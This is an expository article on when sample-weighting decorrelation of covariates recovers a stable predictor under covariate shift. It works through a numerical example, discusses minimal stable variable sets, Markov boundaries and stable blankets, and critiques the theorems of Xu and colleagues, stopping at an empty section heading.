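# Conditions under which decorrelating covariates recovers a stable predictor

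## What decorrelation does and what it is meant to recover

Decorrelation by sample weighting is a technique for fitting a predictor that should stay accurate when the relations among its inputs change. These inputs, called covariates and written together as X, are the observed variables from which the predictor estimates an outcome Y. The technique weights the training samples so that the covariates become independent of one another in the weighted data, then runs an ordinary regression on the weighted samples. It suits cases where a predictor is trained on data from one place or period and used in another, from which no data are available beforehand.

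An environment, such as one hospital, state or year, is a joint distribution of covariates and outcome. The expected outcome depends on the stable covariates, S. The remaining covariates, V, are unstable and add nothing to the prediction once S is known, however strongly they correlate with the outcome. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cats in photographs, where ears, noses and whiskers are stable covariates whatever the setting. A sofa in the background would be an unstable covariate, because sofas often appear in pictures of pet cats but don't improve the prediction once the stable covariates are known.

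A model that relies on the sofa does well on photographs of pets and badly on photographs of strays. The cats are the same in both, and only the link between S and V differs. A predictor that uses V depends on that link keeping the strength and direction it had in training. If the link weakens, V adds noise to the prediction, and if it reverses, V pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

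The joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), and a new environment can differ from the training environment in either. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. For example, a new hospital may admit older patients, but patients with the same age and test results have the same risk as before. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X. For example, a new drug may lower the risk for patients with the same recorded covariates as before. Some definitions, including the one in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), limit concept shift to cases where P(X) stays fixed. The wider definition, which includes any change in P(Y|X), is more practical because both factors can change at once.

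Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart when test inputs fall where there was no training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift are ill-defined in this case, because the training distribution doesn't determine Y at those inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by assuming that the training and test distributions cover the same range of inputs.

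Decorrelation addresses only covariate shift, because its weights depend on the covariates and not on the outcome. Such weights leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged, a fact that *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) also uses to generate new environments from a single dataset. Reweighting the training data induces a covariate shift, which creates an artificial environment where S and V have no association. Decorrelation then fits the regression in that environment.

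### The two steps and where they came from

The procedure begins with a weighting function w(X), positive everywhere and with mean 1, under which all covariates are mutually independent. Weights with this property are independence weights. A natural choice divides the probability that a combination of values would have under independence by the probability that it actually has:

w(x) = P(x₁) P(x₂) … P(x_d) / P(x₁, x₂, …, x_d).

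Combinations of covariate values that occur more often than they would if the covariates were independent get a weight below 1, and those that occur less often get a weight above 1. The analyst then fits a linear regression by weighted least squares, which picks the coefficients b₀ and b that minimise Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b·xᵢ)², where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. A sample with weight 3 therefore counts as three samples.

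The method combines two older ideas. In 2000, Shimodaira proposed correcting for covariate shift by weighting each training sample by the ratio of its test density to its training density, which requires knowing the test distribution. In causal inference, Rosenbaum and Rubin had proposed in 1983 weighting samples so that treated and untreated groups have matching covariates, which requires the analyst to choose a treatment in advance. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues removed both requirements. They treated each covariate in turn as the treatment and looked for a single set of weights that balanced the remaining covariates in every case. Their covariates and outcomes were binary, and they used a neural network to compress the covariates and make balancing easier.

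*Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to linear regression. It computed the weights using a classifier that separates the real data from a copy with its columns resampled independently. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) in practice aimed for linear decorrelation, a weaker goal that requires only zero covariance between every pair of covariates. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) extended decorrelation to the features inside deep networks. In a 2022 perspective article, Peng Cui and Susan Athey presented this work, by then called stable learning, as common ground between causal inference and machine learning. That same year, Xu and colleagues judged that a detailed theory was still missing and supplied one by treating the procedure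 as a way of selecting covariates.

Decorrelation is appealing because it needs training data from only one environment. Other approaches search for relations that hold across several training environments, and Kuang and colleagues objected in 2018 that these approaches cannot handle a shift that is absent from those environments. Decorrelation relies on assumptions in place of the missing data, so whether it works on a given problem depends on whether those assumptions hold.

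### A worked example

Let S take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Y = S + S², so Y is 2 when S is 1 and 0 otherwise. A second covariate, V, is either 1 or −1 and has no effect on Y. In training, V equals 1 with probability 0.9 when S is 1 or −1, and 0.1 when S is 0. An analyst who knows none of this fits the linear model b₀ + b₁S + b₂V to a very large sample. Because it has no term for S², the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of coefficients reproduces the true expected outcome.

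Ordinary least squares, with all weights equal, gives

Ŷ = 0.565 + S + 0.383V.

The coefficient on V is Cov(V, S²)/Var(V) = (16/45)/(209/225) = 80/209, because V acts as a proxy for the missing S² term. Of the 3,000 training samples, 1,900 have V = 1, and S² equals 1 in 1,800 of those (94.7%). The other 1,100 have V = −1, and S² equals 1 in 200 of those (18.2%). The fitted model therefore predicts S + 0.947 when V is 1 and S + 0.182 when V is −1. The number added to S is the training frequency of S² = 1 at that value of V, which is the best estimate of S² available to a model without an S² term. Kuang and colleagues derived the general version in 2020, showing that under least squares the coefficient on V absorbs whatever covariance V has with the part of the outcome function that the model omits.

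Now suppose the predictor moves to an environment where the probabilities for V are swapped, so that V equals 1 with probability 0.1 when S is 1 or −1, and with probability 0.9 when S is 0. The rule Y = S + S² still holds, which makes this a pure covariate shift. For 3,000 samples in each environment, the six combinations of S and V look like this:

| S | V | Y | Training count | Weight | Weighted count | Count after swap | Squared error, unweighted fit | Squared error, weighted fit |
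|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 900 | 0.704 | 633 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.111 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 100 | 3.667 | 367 | 900 | 0.669 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 6.333 | 633 | 900 | 0.898 | 0.444 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 900 | 0.407 | 367 | 100 | 0.033 | 0.444 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 900 | 0.704 | 633 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.111 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 100 | 3.667 | 367 | 900 | 0.669 | 0.111 |

The weights are P(S)P(V)/P(S, V). For S = 1 and V = 1, for instance, P(S) is 1/3, P(V) is 19/30 and the joint probability is 0.3, which gives 0.704. In the weighted counts every value of S comes with 633 samples at V = 1 and 367 at V = −1. S no longer carries any information about V, so V has zero covariance with S and with S², and weighted least squares returns

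Ŷ = 0.667 + S.

V gets the coefficient 0 and S gets 1. The mean squared error is the sum of each squared error times its count, divided by 3,000. For the unweighted fit, it rises from 0.086 in training to 0.672 after the swap. For the weighted fit, it is 0.222 both times.

So the weighted fit does worse than the unweighted fit on data like the training data, which Kuang and colleagues said in 2020 should be expected. Decorrelation therefore helps only if the environment changes enough. Let q be the probability that V equals 1 when S is 1 or −1, and 1 − q the probability when S is 0. The unweighted fit then has mean squared error 0.7455 − 0.7326q, which is below the weighted fit's 0.222 as long as q is above about 0.714. An analyst who expects q to fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would do better without the weights, but one who cannot rule out a reversal has a good reason to use them.

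The early papers accounted for this trade-off when scoring methods. Kuang and colleagues in 2018 defined the stable prediction problem as keeping both the average error across environments and the standard deviation of that error small. With the training and swapped environments counted equally, the unweighted fit has an average root mean squared error of 0.557 and a standard deviation of 0.372, while the weighted fit has an average of 0.471 and a standard deviation of zero.

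Linear decorrelation would not have helped in this example. S and V already have zero covariance in the training data when every sample weight equals 1, yet V still gets a coefficient of 0.383 because it is associated with S². Making S and V fully independent would remove that association. So would a decorrelation step that includes S² as an extra column, an extension that Kuang and colleagues allow for.

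The intercept also matters. Xu and colleagues define their independence weights so that every covariate also has a weighted mean of zero. Here V has a weighted mean of 4/15, so a regression with no intercept would give it a coefficient of 8/45, about 0.178, even though the weighted covariates are perfectly independent.

### Three meanings of "recover"

The weighted fit no longer uses V. Whether it has recovered a stable predictor depends on which predictor researchers want to recover, and they have differed on this.

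One meaning of recovery is finding the right covariates. The analyst uses the weighted regression to select covariates, keeping those with non-zero coefficients, and hopes that these are exactly S. Xu and colleagues prove their results for this meaning. Their target is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of covariates that gives the same expected outcome as all of X. In the example, the coefficients 1 and 0 correctly identify S, but they don't determine how to predict Y from S.

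Shen and colleagues model the outcome as a linear part, plus a bias term b(x) that never exceeds some bound δ in size, plus noise. The linear part is the stable structure, and they aim to estimate its coefficients with an error of the order of δ, however strongly the covariates correlate. In the example, the weighted slope of 1 matches the coefficient of S in Y = S + S², but partly because of how S happens to be distributed. If S were −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, independence weights that preserve those probabilities would still give V a coefficient of zero, but the slope on S would be 1.2. Neither slope is wrong, since S + S² is also 1.2S plus the remainder S² − 0.2S. When the true relation is curved, the coefficient of the best straight line depends on how the data are distributed, and it is correct only up to the size of the part that the line leaves out.

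The most demanding meaning is the right prediction function, the rule that gives the expected outcome at every value of X. In 2018 Kuang and colleagues framed their aim this way, as learning the probability of each outcome given the stable covariates. The weighted line in the example is not that function. It predicts 1/3 too little when S is 1 or −1 and 2/3 too much when S is 0, and this misfit accounts for all of the 0.222 error. The error stayed the same after the swap because the swap did not change the distribution of S. But it would rise to 0.444 in an environment where S is always 0, and fall to 0.111 in one where S is always 1 or −1. The weights therefore protect only against changes in the link between S and V.

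Recovering the function requires a second fit. Once the weighted regression has singled out S, the analyst can discard V and train a more flexible model on S alone. If that model includes an S² term, its error is zero in both environments. In their synthetic experiments, Xu and colleagues keep the five top-ranked covariates out of ten and train a neural network on them. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, also select covariates and then retrain. A theorem about selecting covariates does not guarantee that the weighted line itself will be accurate if deployed.

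### Conditions to check

The example works because its construction leaves nothing to chance. The probabilities are known, all six combinations of S and V occur, and Y follows the same rule before and after the swap. Real data offer no such assurance. Kuang and colleagues simply assumed in 2018 that no unobserved confounders exist, and they called their requirement that all combinations of covariates occur a strong one. According to Yu, Cui and colleagues, it is almost impossible to learn weights that bring complete independence from a finite sample, so unstable covariates can keep sizeable coefficients. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, add that weighting makes less effective use of the samples and so inflates the variance of the estimates. For a given problem, these are the conditions to check:

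- A single smallest set of covariates gives the same expected outcome as all of X, and that expectation is what the loss function rewards.
- Every stable covariate keeps a linear correlation with Y after weighting, so that the regression does not drop it.
- The model is misspecified in a way that lets weights change the fit.
- Overlap: every combination of values the covariates can take separately also occurs jointly with positive probability.
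- Weight capacity: the chosen family of weights, with its form and bounds, can represent independence weights at the available sample size.
- The sample is large enough to keep the errors in the estimated weights and coefficients small.
- No concept shift: the distribution of Y given X is the same in training and at test.
- No hidden confounder: no unobserved variable both affects the outcome and is associated with the observed covariates.

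## Defining the target: the minimal stable variable set

The first condition is that there is a unique smallest set of covariates that predicts Y as well as all of X does. That set must also be the right one to use in a new environment. Xu and colleagues prove both from two assumptions. Their proofs don't involve sample weights, so they establish which covariates the weighted regression should select, but not whether it selects them.

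### The formal problem

The analyst has samples from a training distribution P_tr and must predict Y under a test distribution P_te without any data from it. Assumption 1.1 of Xu and colleagues limits how far the two can differ:

P_te(X, Y) = P_te(X) P_tr(Y|X), and P_te has the same support as P_tr.

The equation allows covariate shift but not concept shift. The support, which is the set of combinations of covariate values that can occur, must stay the same. New combinations would leave Y undetermined, and if some disappeared, a smaller set of covariates might be enough. In the earlier example, no covariates are needed in an environment where S is always 0.

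Assumption 2.1, strict positivity, is the overlap condition applied to the training distribution. Independence weights also require it, but its purpose here is to make the minimal stable variable set unique.

The function m(x) = E[Y|X = x] is the expected outcome when all covariates are known. A stable variable set is any subset A of the covariates with E[Y|A] = E[Y|X] in the training distribution, so m depends only on the covariates in A. A minimal stable variable set is a stable variable set with no stable proper subset. In the earlier example, {S} and {S, V} are both stable, and {S} is minimal. Because the definition refers only to the training distribution, the set can be the target of a method that uses data from a single environment.

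### Why a stable set is optimal at test

Theorem 3.1 connects this training property to performance at test. It assumes that the learner can approximate any conditional expectation and that the performance metric reaches its best value only when the learner estimates E[Y|X] accurately under P_te. A set of covariates is optimal if the learner reaches this best value using only that set. Under these assumptions, a set is optimal at test exactly when it is stable in training, and minimal and optimal at test exactly when it is a minimal stable variable set in training.

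For squared error, the proof starts from a decomposition. Let g(A) be any prediction that uses only the covariates in A. Then

E_te[(Y − g(A))²] = E_te[(Y − m(X))²] + E_te[(m(X) − g(A))²].

The cross term is zero because Y − m(X) has mean zero at every value of X, and by Assumption 1.1 this holds at test as well as in training. No predictor can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if g(A) equals m(X) at every value of X that occurs at test.

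If A is stable, m(X) is a function of A alone on the training support. The test support is the same, so the learner can take g to be that function, which makes the second term zero. Conversely, if A is optimal at test, a learner using A must also make the second term zero, because a learner using all of X can. So m(X) is again a function of A on the shared support. Averaging over the remaining covariates in training does not change that function, so E[Y|A] = E[Y|X] there and A is stable. The optimal sets and the stable sets are therefore the same, as are their minimal members.

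Xu and colleagues give a shorter proof. They note that m is the same in both distributions, then apply a lemma about a single distribution. They don't address the fact that E[Y|A] can change between environments when A is not stable, even though m stays fixed. In the earlier example, the expected outcome given V alone is 0.947 at V = 1 and 0.182 at V = −1. The swap exchanges these two values but leaves the expected outcome given S alone unchanged.

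### Why there is only one minimal set

Theorem 3.2 is the first result to use positivity. It states that a minimal stable variable set exists and is unique, and that the stable sets are exactly the sets that contain it.

A minimal stable set exists. All of X is stable, so an analyst could start there and drop covariates for as long as the remaining set stays stable. With finitely many covariates, this process must end at a minimal stable set.

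Uniqueness rests on a lemma: if A and B are both stable, so is their intersection. Let C be the covariates that A and B share, A′ those only in A, and B′ those only in B. Since A is stable, m(x) equals some function g(c, a′). Since B is stable, m(x) also equals some function h(c, b′). Hence

g(c, a′) = h(c, b′)

at every combination that occurs. Positivity guarantees that every value of A′ occurs together with every value of B′. So hold c and b′ fixed and let a′ run through all its values. The right-hand side stays constant, so the left-hand side must as well. The expected outcome therefore depends on c alone, which makes C stable.

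There is only one minimal stable set, M. If there were two, their intersection would be a stable set inside both, and since neither has a stable proper subset, the intersection would equal each of them. By the same reasoning, every stable set contains M. Any set that contains M is also stable, because m is a function of M, so if M holds k of the d covariates, there are 2^(d−k) stable sets. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, M holds five of the ten covariates, so 32 of the 1,024 subsets are stable, and by Theorem 3.1 all 32 are optimal.

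An analyst can check membership of M one covariate at a time, because a covariate belongs to M exactly when removing it alone from the full set changes the expected outcome. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) offers a test for this. The test multiplies the residual from a regression of Y on the other covariates by a function of all the covariates. If the covariate being tested adds nothing to the expected outcome, the product has mean zero for any function, so the method searches for a function that gives a non-zero mean.

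### Covariates that are copies of each other

Let X₁ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let Y = X₁ plus noise. Then {X₁} and {X₂} are both stable, and both are minimal because the only smaller set is the empty one, which predicts 0 in every case. The minimal stable set is therefore not unique. The uniqueness proof fails here because the combinations (1, −1) and (−1, 1) never occur, so X₁ cannot vary while X₂ is held fixed. Checking variables one at a time also fails, because removing either copy does not worsen the prediction, so both look dispensable, but removing both leaves only the constant prediction 0.

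This matters if the copies later differ. Suppose X₂ is a second sensor that breaks and returns 1 or −1 at random. A predictor that relies on X₂ then has a mean squared error of 2 plus the noise variance. Excluding the noise variance, that is twice the error of always predicting 0. A predictor that relies on X₁ is unaffected, but no amount of training data would have shown which variable to keep. Assumption 1.1 excludes this case because the broken sensor produces combinations outside the training support, but real sensors can break and violate the assumption.

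The theorem holds for near-copies but is of little practical help with them. If X₂ differs from X₁ in one sample out of a thousand on average, positivity holds and {X₁} is the unique minimal set. But only samples where the two differ provide evidence that the set is {X₁} rather than {X₂}, and a dataset of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none.

Uniqueness can fail even when no variable is an exact copy of another. Peters (2014) constructs an example in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*. A is uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and B is A plus noise of at most 0.3. The outcome is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. A and B are different continuous variables with a joint density, but they always have the same sign. Only the sign matters for predicting the outcome, so {A} and {B} are both minimal.

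Uniqueness also does not require strict positivity. For continuous densities, Peters shows that the corresponding property of conditional independence holds exactly when lines parallel to the axes can link all the separate pieces of the support. The same reasoning applies to expected outcomes, because the lemma requires only that any combination can be reached from any other by changing one side at a time. For example, a patient's age at diagnosis cannot exceed their current age, so positivity fails, but such routes exist and the minimal set is still unique. Independence weights do not exist in this case, so decorrelation may be unable to reach the target even when it is unique.

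Researchers disagree about how often uniqueness fails in practice. *Amortized Nonlinear Variable Selection with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) treats positivity as an identifiability condition that rules out exact relations between variables. Strobl and Visweswaran (2015), in *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models*, consider positivity or a connected support mild and expect most real distributions to satisfy one or the other. Researchers studying gene expression are less optimistic, and *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* studies distributions in which several non-redundant groups of genes predict a trait equally well. Strobl and Visweswaran reply that this apparent multiplicity could be an artifact of small samples. Under either explanation, an analyst with one dataset cannot tell from the data which covariate to keep.

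### The Markov boundary

The minimal stable variable set is similar to the Markov boundary, a concept statisticians had long before stable learning. A Markov blanket of Y is a set of covariates that, once known, makes Y independent of all the others, and the Markov boundary is a minimal Markov blanket. The Markov boundary preserves the whole distribution of Y given X, whereas the minimal stable variable set preserves only its mean.

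The Markov boundary and the minimal stable variable set can differ, as an example from Strobl and Visweswaran shows. Let Y = f(X₁) plus normal noise whose variance depends on X₂. The distribution of Y depends on both covariates, so the Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}, but its expected value is f(X₁), so the minimal stable variable set is {X₁}.

For example, suppose X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has standard deviation 1 when X₂ is 0 and 3 when X₂ is 1. The best mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 with or without X₂, but X₂ does matter for prediction intervals. An interval that ignores X₂ must be f(X₁) ± 4.93 to cover 95% of outcomes in training. If X₂ is almost always 1 in a new environment, coverage drops to about 90%. The mean squared error there rises to about 9, and no predictor can do better. A stable set gives the best available prediction of the mean in each environment,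 but its error can still vary between environments.

Theorem A.2 of Xu and colleagues states the general relation:

BL(Y) ⊆ Stable(Y) and MinStable(Y) ⊆ BD(Y),

where BL(Y) is the collection of Markov blankets, Stable(Y) the collection of stable sets, MinStable(Y) the minimal stable variable set and BD(Y) the Markov boundary. The theorem's wording has the first part backwards, since it calls every stable variable set a Markov blanket. The formula is right. If the whole distribution of Y given X depends only on A, then so does its mean, which makes every blanket a stable set. In the example {X₁} is stable but is not a blanket.

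Their Theorem A.3 is the counterpart of Theorem 3.1 for metrics that score the whole distribution. Under such a metric, the optimal sets at test are the Markov blankets, and the minimal one is the Markov boundary. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) similarly shows that, within a single distribution, the Markov boundary is the smallest set that minimises the target's conditional entropy, and that larger sets containing it do equally well.

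Xu and colleagues claim two advantages for their smaller set, and both need qualifying. They say that regression and binary classification don't need every variable in the Markov boundary. This is true of regression, but when Y is 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that Y is 1, which determines the whole distribution, so the two sets are identical. They also say that their set is easier to find, citing Shah and Peters's 2020 result on the difficulty of testing conditional independence. For continuous data, a test that controls false positives under every conditionally independent distribution has no power against any alternative. But every conditionally independent distribution also satisfies the weaker condition on the mean, so a test of that condition must control false positives under even more distributions and has the same problem. Both kinds of test need further assumptions,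 such as accurate regression estimates.

### Direct causes and the stable blanket

The minimal stable variable set can differ from the set of direct causes of Y. Xu and colleagues equate the two for the model Y = f(S) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of all covariates, and this is correct if f depends on every covariate in S. But the independence of ε rules out covariates that are effects of Y, because an effect of Y carries information about the noise in Y. Without that assumption, the minimal set can include effects of Y, such as a symptom that helps to predict a disease without causing it. The minimal set also excludes any direct cause that changes only the variance of Y.

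Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define the stable blanket, a set of covariates chosen with explicit attention to the effects of Y. Constructing it requires a causal graph and a list of the variables on which interventions act, where an intervention is an outside change to how a variable arises. The analyst discards the direct effects of Y that interventions change, along with everything downstream of them, and takes the smallest set of remaining covariates that separates Y from the rest. This set contains the direct causes of Y, any direct effects that were not discarded, and the other direct causes of those effects. The stable blanket equals the Markov boundary when there are no interventions, and contains only the direct causes when interventions act on every variable except Y.

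A small model, adapted from theirs, shows how the sets differ. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ and X₃ are effects:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + I + noise, X₃ = Y + noise.

All noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The intervention I is 0 in training and 3 in a new environment. In training the expected outcome is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃)/3, so all three covariates belong to the minimal stable variable set.

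| Target | Covariates | Mean squared error, I = 0 | Mean squared error, I = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal stable variable set, Markov boundary | X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Stable blanket | X₁, X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direct causes | X₁ | 1 | 1 |

The intervention changes the expected outcome to (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ − 3)/3. This is concept shift, so Assumption 1.1 fails and Theorem 3.1 does not apply. If instead only the distribution of X₁ changes, the formula for the expected outcome stays the same, all three errors stay at their training values, and a predictor that used only direct causes would have three times the necessary error. As long as no intervention acts on a direct effect of Y, the stable blanket is the Markov boundary, and the minimal stable variable set is the Markov boundary without the covariates that don't affect the expected outcome.

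The training data look the same whether or not someone will later intervene on X₂, so a method that uses data from only one environment cannot find the stable blanket. Pfister and colleagues use several environments and assume that these reveal the relevant interventions. If the analyst can't rule out interventions on any covariate, direct causes are the cautious choice. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) notes that direct causes predict Y in the same way in every environment as long as nothing intervenes on Y, and proves that a set with this property is optimal when an adversary picks the environment.

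*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors that remove the influence of changeable mechanisms. In its counterexample, Y affects a covariate whose mechanism can change, and both affect a third covariate whose own mechanism is stable. Including the third covariate can make the worst-case error larger than leaving it out, so using more stable information does not always help when mechanisms change. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) shows that with unobserved variables, some causal graphs have no set of covariates that stays reliable across environments.

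### Which losses the definition fits

Theorem 3.1 applies only when the expected outcome is the best prediction. This holds for squared error, as the decomposition showed, and for binary cross-entropy, −Y log q − (1 − Y) log(1 − q), whose average is lowest when the predicted probability q equals E[Y|X]. *Local Fréchet regression with polyspherical predictors* (2026) proves a parallel result for outcomes that are points in a metric space. Under squared distance, there is again a unique smallest set of covariates that predicts as well as all of them, and another set does so exactly when it contains the smallest one.

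Absolute error does not qualify, because the median minimizes it, not the mean. Suppose half the patients in a study are on a ward that bills everyone 1, and the other half are on a ward that bills 90% of patients nothing and the rest 10. The mean bill is 1 on both wards, so the minimal stable variable set is empty. But the medians are 1 and 0, so using the ward improves the prediction. The best predictor that uses it has an average absolute error of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the best one that doesn't.

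Classification accuracy fails in a different way, because the smallest set with the best two-class accuracy need not be unique, as *On reliable discovery of molecular signatures* points out. Positivity doesn't make it unique. Suppose two binary covariates are independent and balanced, and P(Y = 1) is 0.9 when both are 1, 0.1 when both are 0, and 0.5 when they differ. Predicting Y from either covariate alone is right 70% of the time, and so is predicting from both. Each covariate alone is therefore a minimal set for accuracy, but the expected outcome depends on both.

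E[Y|X] has no meaning when Y has three or more unordered classes, such as cat, dog and horse, and Xu and colleagues leave that case to future work. Numbering the classes 1, 2 and 3 doesn't help, because an input that is certain to be a dog and one that is equally likely to be a cat or a horse would both have an expected value of 2. Giving each class its own 0-or-1 indicator and requiring every indicator's expected value to be preserved would make the Markov boundary the target, because those expected values are the class probabilities.

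### Why prefer the smallest set

The full set of covariates X is trivially stable, so by Theorem 3.1 it is also optimal at test. With unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function, keeping every covariate gives the same predictions as using the minimal set, whatever the covariate shift. The other covariates therefore do no harm under the theorem's conditions, although Xu and colleagues recommend the minimal set because it reduces their negative impact.

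The same holds for simpler learners whenever the model is correctly specified. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, after a covariate shift, the error of a correctly specified linear model fitted to n training samples exceeds the noise variance by only about 1/n. V did damage in the earlier example because the linear model there was misspecified.

With a flexible learner, then, the statistical case for the minimal set comes from finite samples. Return to that example, add noise of variance 1 to Y, and let the learner estimate a separate mean for each combination of covariate values. This learner is never misspecified. With 300 training samples in the expected proportions, each value of S has 100 samples. Splitting by V as well gives three combinations with 90 samples and three with only 10. The variance of an estimated mean is 1 divided by the number of samples behind it, so the error added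 by estimation is the average of these variances, weighted by how often each combination occurs at test:

| Covariates used | Added error, training environment | Added error, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| S and V | 0.020 | 0.091 |

Including V doubles the added error in training and multiplies it by nine after the swap, because the combinations that were rare in training now make up 90% of the data. A covariate that does no harm in theory can therefore hurt a flexible model under covariate shift. This is consistent with the simulations by Xu and colleagues, where a neural network did best at test with exactly the five covariates in the minimal set. With 30,000 samples, the added errors after the swap fall to 0.0001 without V and 0.0009 with it, so dropping V gains little accuracy. The remaining reasons to drop it are practical. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal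 thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* lists three for medicine: a model with fewer predictors costs less to collect data for, is easier to use in other settings, and is easier for doctors to interpret.

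## Reading the weighted regression: which covariates it drops and keeps

An analyst who selects covariates by their coefficients in the weighted regression treats those with a coefficient of zero as unstable and the rest as stable. Xu and colleagues support this reading with two theorems that assume unlimited data and exact weights. They prove correctly in Theorem 5.1 that covariates outside the minimal stable variable set have coefficients of exactly zero. Theorem 5.2 concerns covariates inside the set and is false as stated, because some of them get a coefficient of zero under every weighting the theorem allows. A non-zero coefficient is therefore much better evidence that a covariate is stable than a zero coefficient is that it is unstable.

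### Why unstable covariates get a coefficient of zero

Weighting turns the training distribution into P_w(x, y) = w(x) P(x, y). E_w, Var_w and Cov_w denote means, variances and covariances under P_w. Theorem 5.1 assumes strict positivity, weights that make the covariates mutually independent with weighted means of zero, and finite weighted second moments for X and Y. Under these assumptions, any covariate Xᵢ outside the minimal stable variable set has a coefficient of zero in the weighted regression.

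The proof begins with Lemma C.3, which shows that the weights leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged:

P_w(y|x) = w(x) P(x, y) / Σ_y′ w(x) P(x, y′) = P(x, y) / P(x) = P(y|x).

The factor w(x) is the same for every value of Y, so it cancels, and the expected outcome m(x) is the same function before and after weighting. The proof has four more steps, in which X₋ᵢ stands for all covariates except Xᵢ.

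| Step | Result | Assumption used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expected outcome at x is still m(x) | The weights are positive and depend on X only |
| 2 | m(X) = f(X₋ᵢ) for some function f | Xᵢ is outside the minimal stable variable set |
| 3 | E_w[XᵢY] = E_w[Xᵢ f(X₋ᵢ)] | Steps 1 and 2, finite second moments |
| 4 | E_w[Xᵢ f(X₋ᵢ)] = E_w[Xᵢ] E_w[f(X₋ᵢ)], so Cov_w(Xᵢ, Y) = 0 | Xᵢ is independent of all the other covariates jointly |
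| 5 | The coefficient is Cov_w(Xᵢ, Y) / Var_w(Xᵢ) = 0 | The covariates have zero covariance with each other, and either their weighted means are zero or the regression has an intercept |

No step requires f to be linear, so the result holds under misspecification. The noise in Y can also vary with X, since only its mean matters. None of the five steps uses strict positivity, which matters only for whether the set is unique and the weights exist.

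The theorem assumes more independence than its proof needs. If V as a group is independent of S as a group, every unstable covariate still has zero covariance with Y, and the covariance matrix splits into one block for S and one for V. The coefficients on V are then zero even if the stable covariates remain correlated with one another. In 2022 Yu and colleagues used this fact to build a method that estimates the probability μᵢ that each covariate is stable, then multiplies the covariance of each pair by 1 − μᵢμⱼ before penalizing it. Two covariates that are both probably stable can stay correlated, so the method doesn't need extreme weights to decorrelate them.

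Step 1 is easy to violate in practice. The algorithms in Kuang et al. (2018) and Kuang et al. (2020) learn the weights and coefficients together by minimizing the weighted prediction error over both. Samples with large errors then tend to get smaller weights, which makes the weights depend on Y. Suppose that at some x the outcome is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so m(x) = 1. If the zeros get a weight of 1.5 and the twos a weight of 0.5, the weighted expected outcome at x falls to 0.5, although the total weight at x hasn't changed. Lemma C.3 covers only the two-step procedure, in which the analyst fixes the weights before using Y.

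### The earlier binary version

Kuang and colleagues proved a forerunner of Theorem 5.1 in 2018, for covariates and outcomes that are 0 or 1. They weight each sample with covariate values x by 1/P̂(x), where P̂(x) is the share of samples with those values. According to their Proposition 3, these weights make p covariates independent if all 2^p combinations of values occur in the data. Every combination gets a total weight of n, because nP̂(x) of the n samples have the values x and each has weight 1/P̂(x). All combinations are therefore equally common in the weighted data, and each covariate is 1 half the time regardless of the others' values.

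Proposition 4 adds that V is then independent of Y:

P_w(y|v) = E_w[P(y|S) | V = v] = E_w[P(y|S)] = P_w(y).

The first equality holds because weighting does not change P(y|x) and Y depends on the covariates only through S. The second holds because S and V are independent after weighting. This is the argument of steps 1 to 4 with probabilities in place of means, and the two arguments are equivalent for a binary outcome.

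Step 5 does not apply to the 2018 method, which uses logistic regression, because logistic coefficients are not a covariance divided by a variance. But if the model has an intercept, b_V = 0 still minimizes the loss. At any fixed value v, the term b_V·v only shifts the intercept, and the same intercept is best at every v because S and Y have the same weighted joint distribution at every v. This argument works for other losses too, but the 2018 objective as printed has no intercept. Without one, V can get a nonzero coefficient even when V and Y are independent. Suppose the only covariate is V, which is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 with probability 0.9 regardless of V. The model must predict 0.5 when V is 0, and it can predict 0.9 when V is 1 only if V's coefficient is log 9, about 2.2.

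Another gap between the propositions and the algorithm is that the balancing objective can reach zero without making the covariates mutually independent. The objective compares the mean of one covariate between samples where another is 1 and samples where it is 0. Proposition 3 shows that the weights 1/P̂(x) bring this objective to zero, but other weights can too, because it checks covariates only two at a time and pairwise independence does not imply mutual independence.

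### Why zero covariance is not enough

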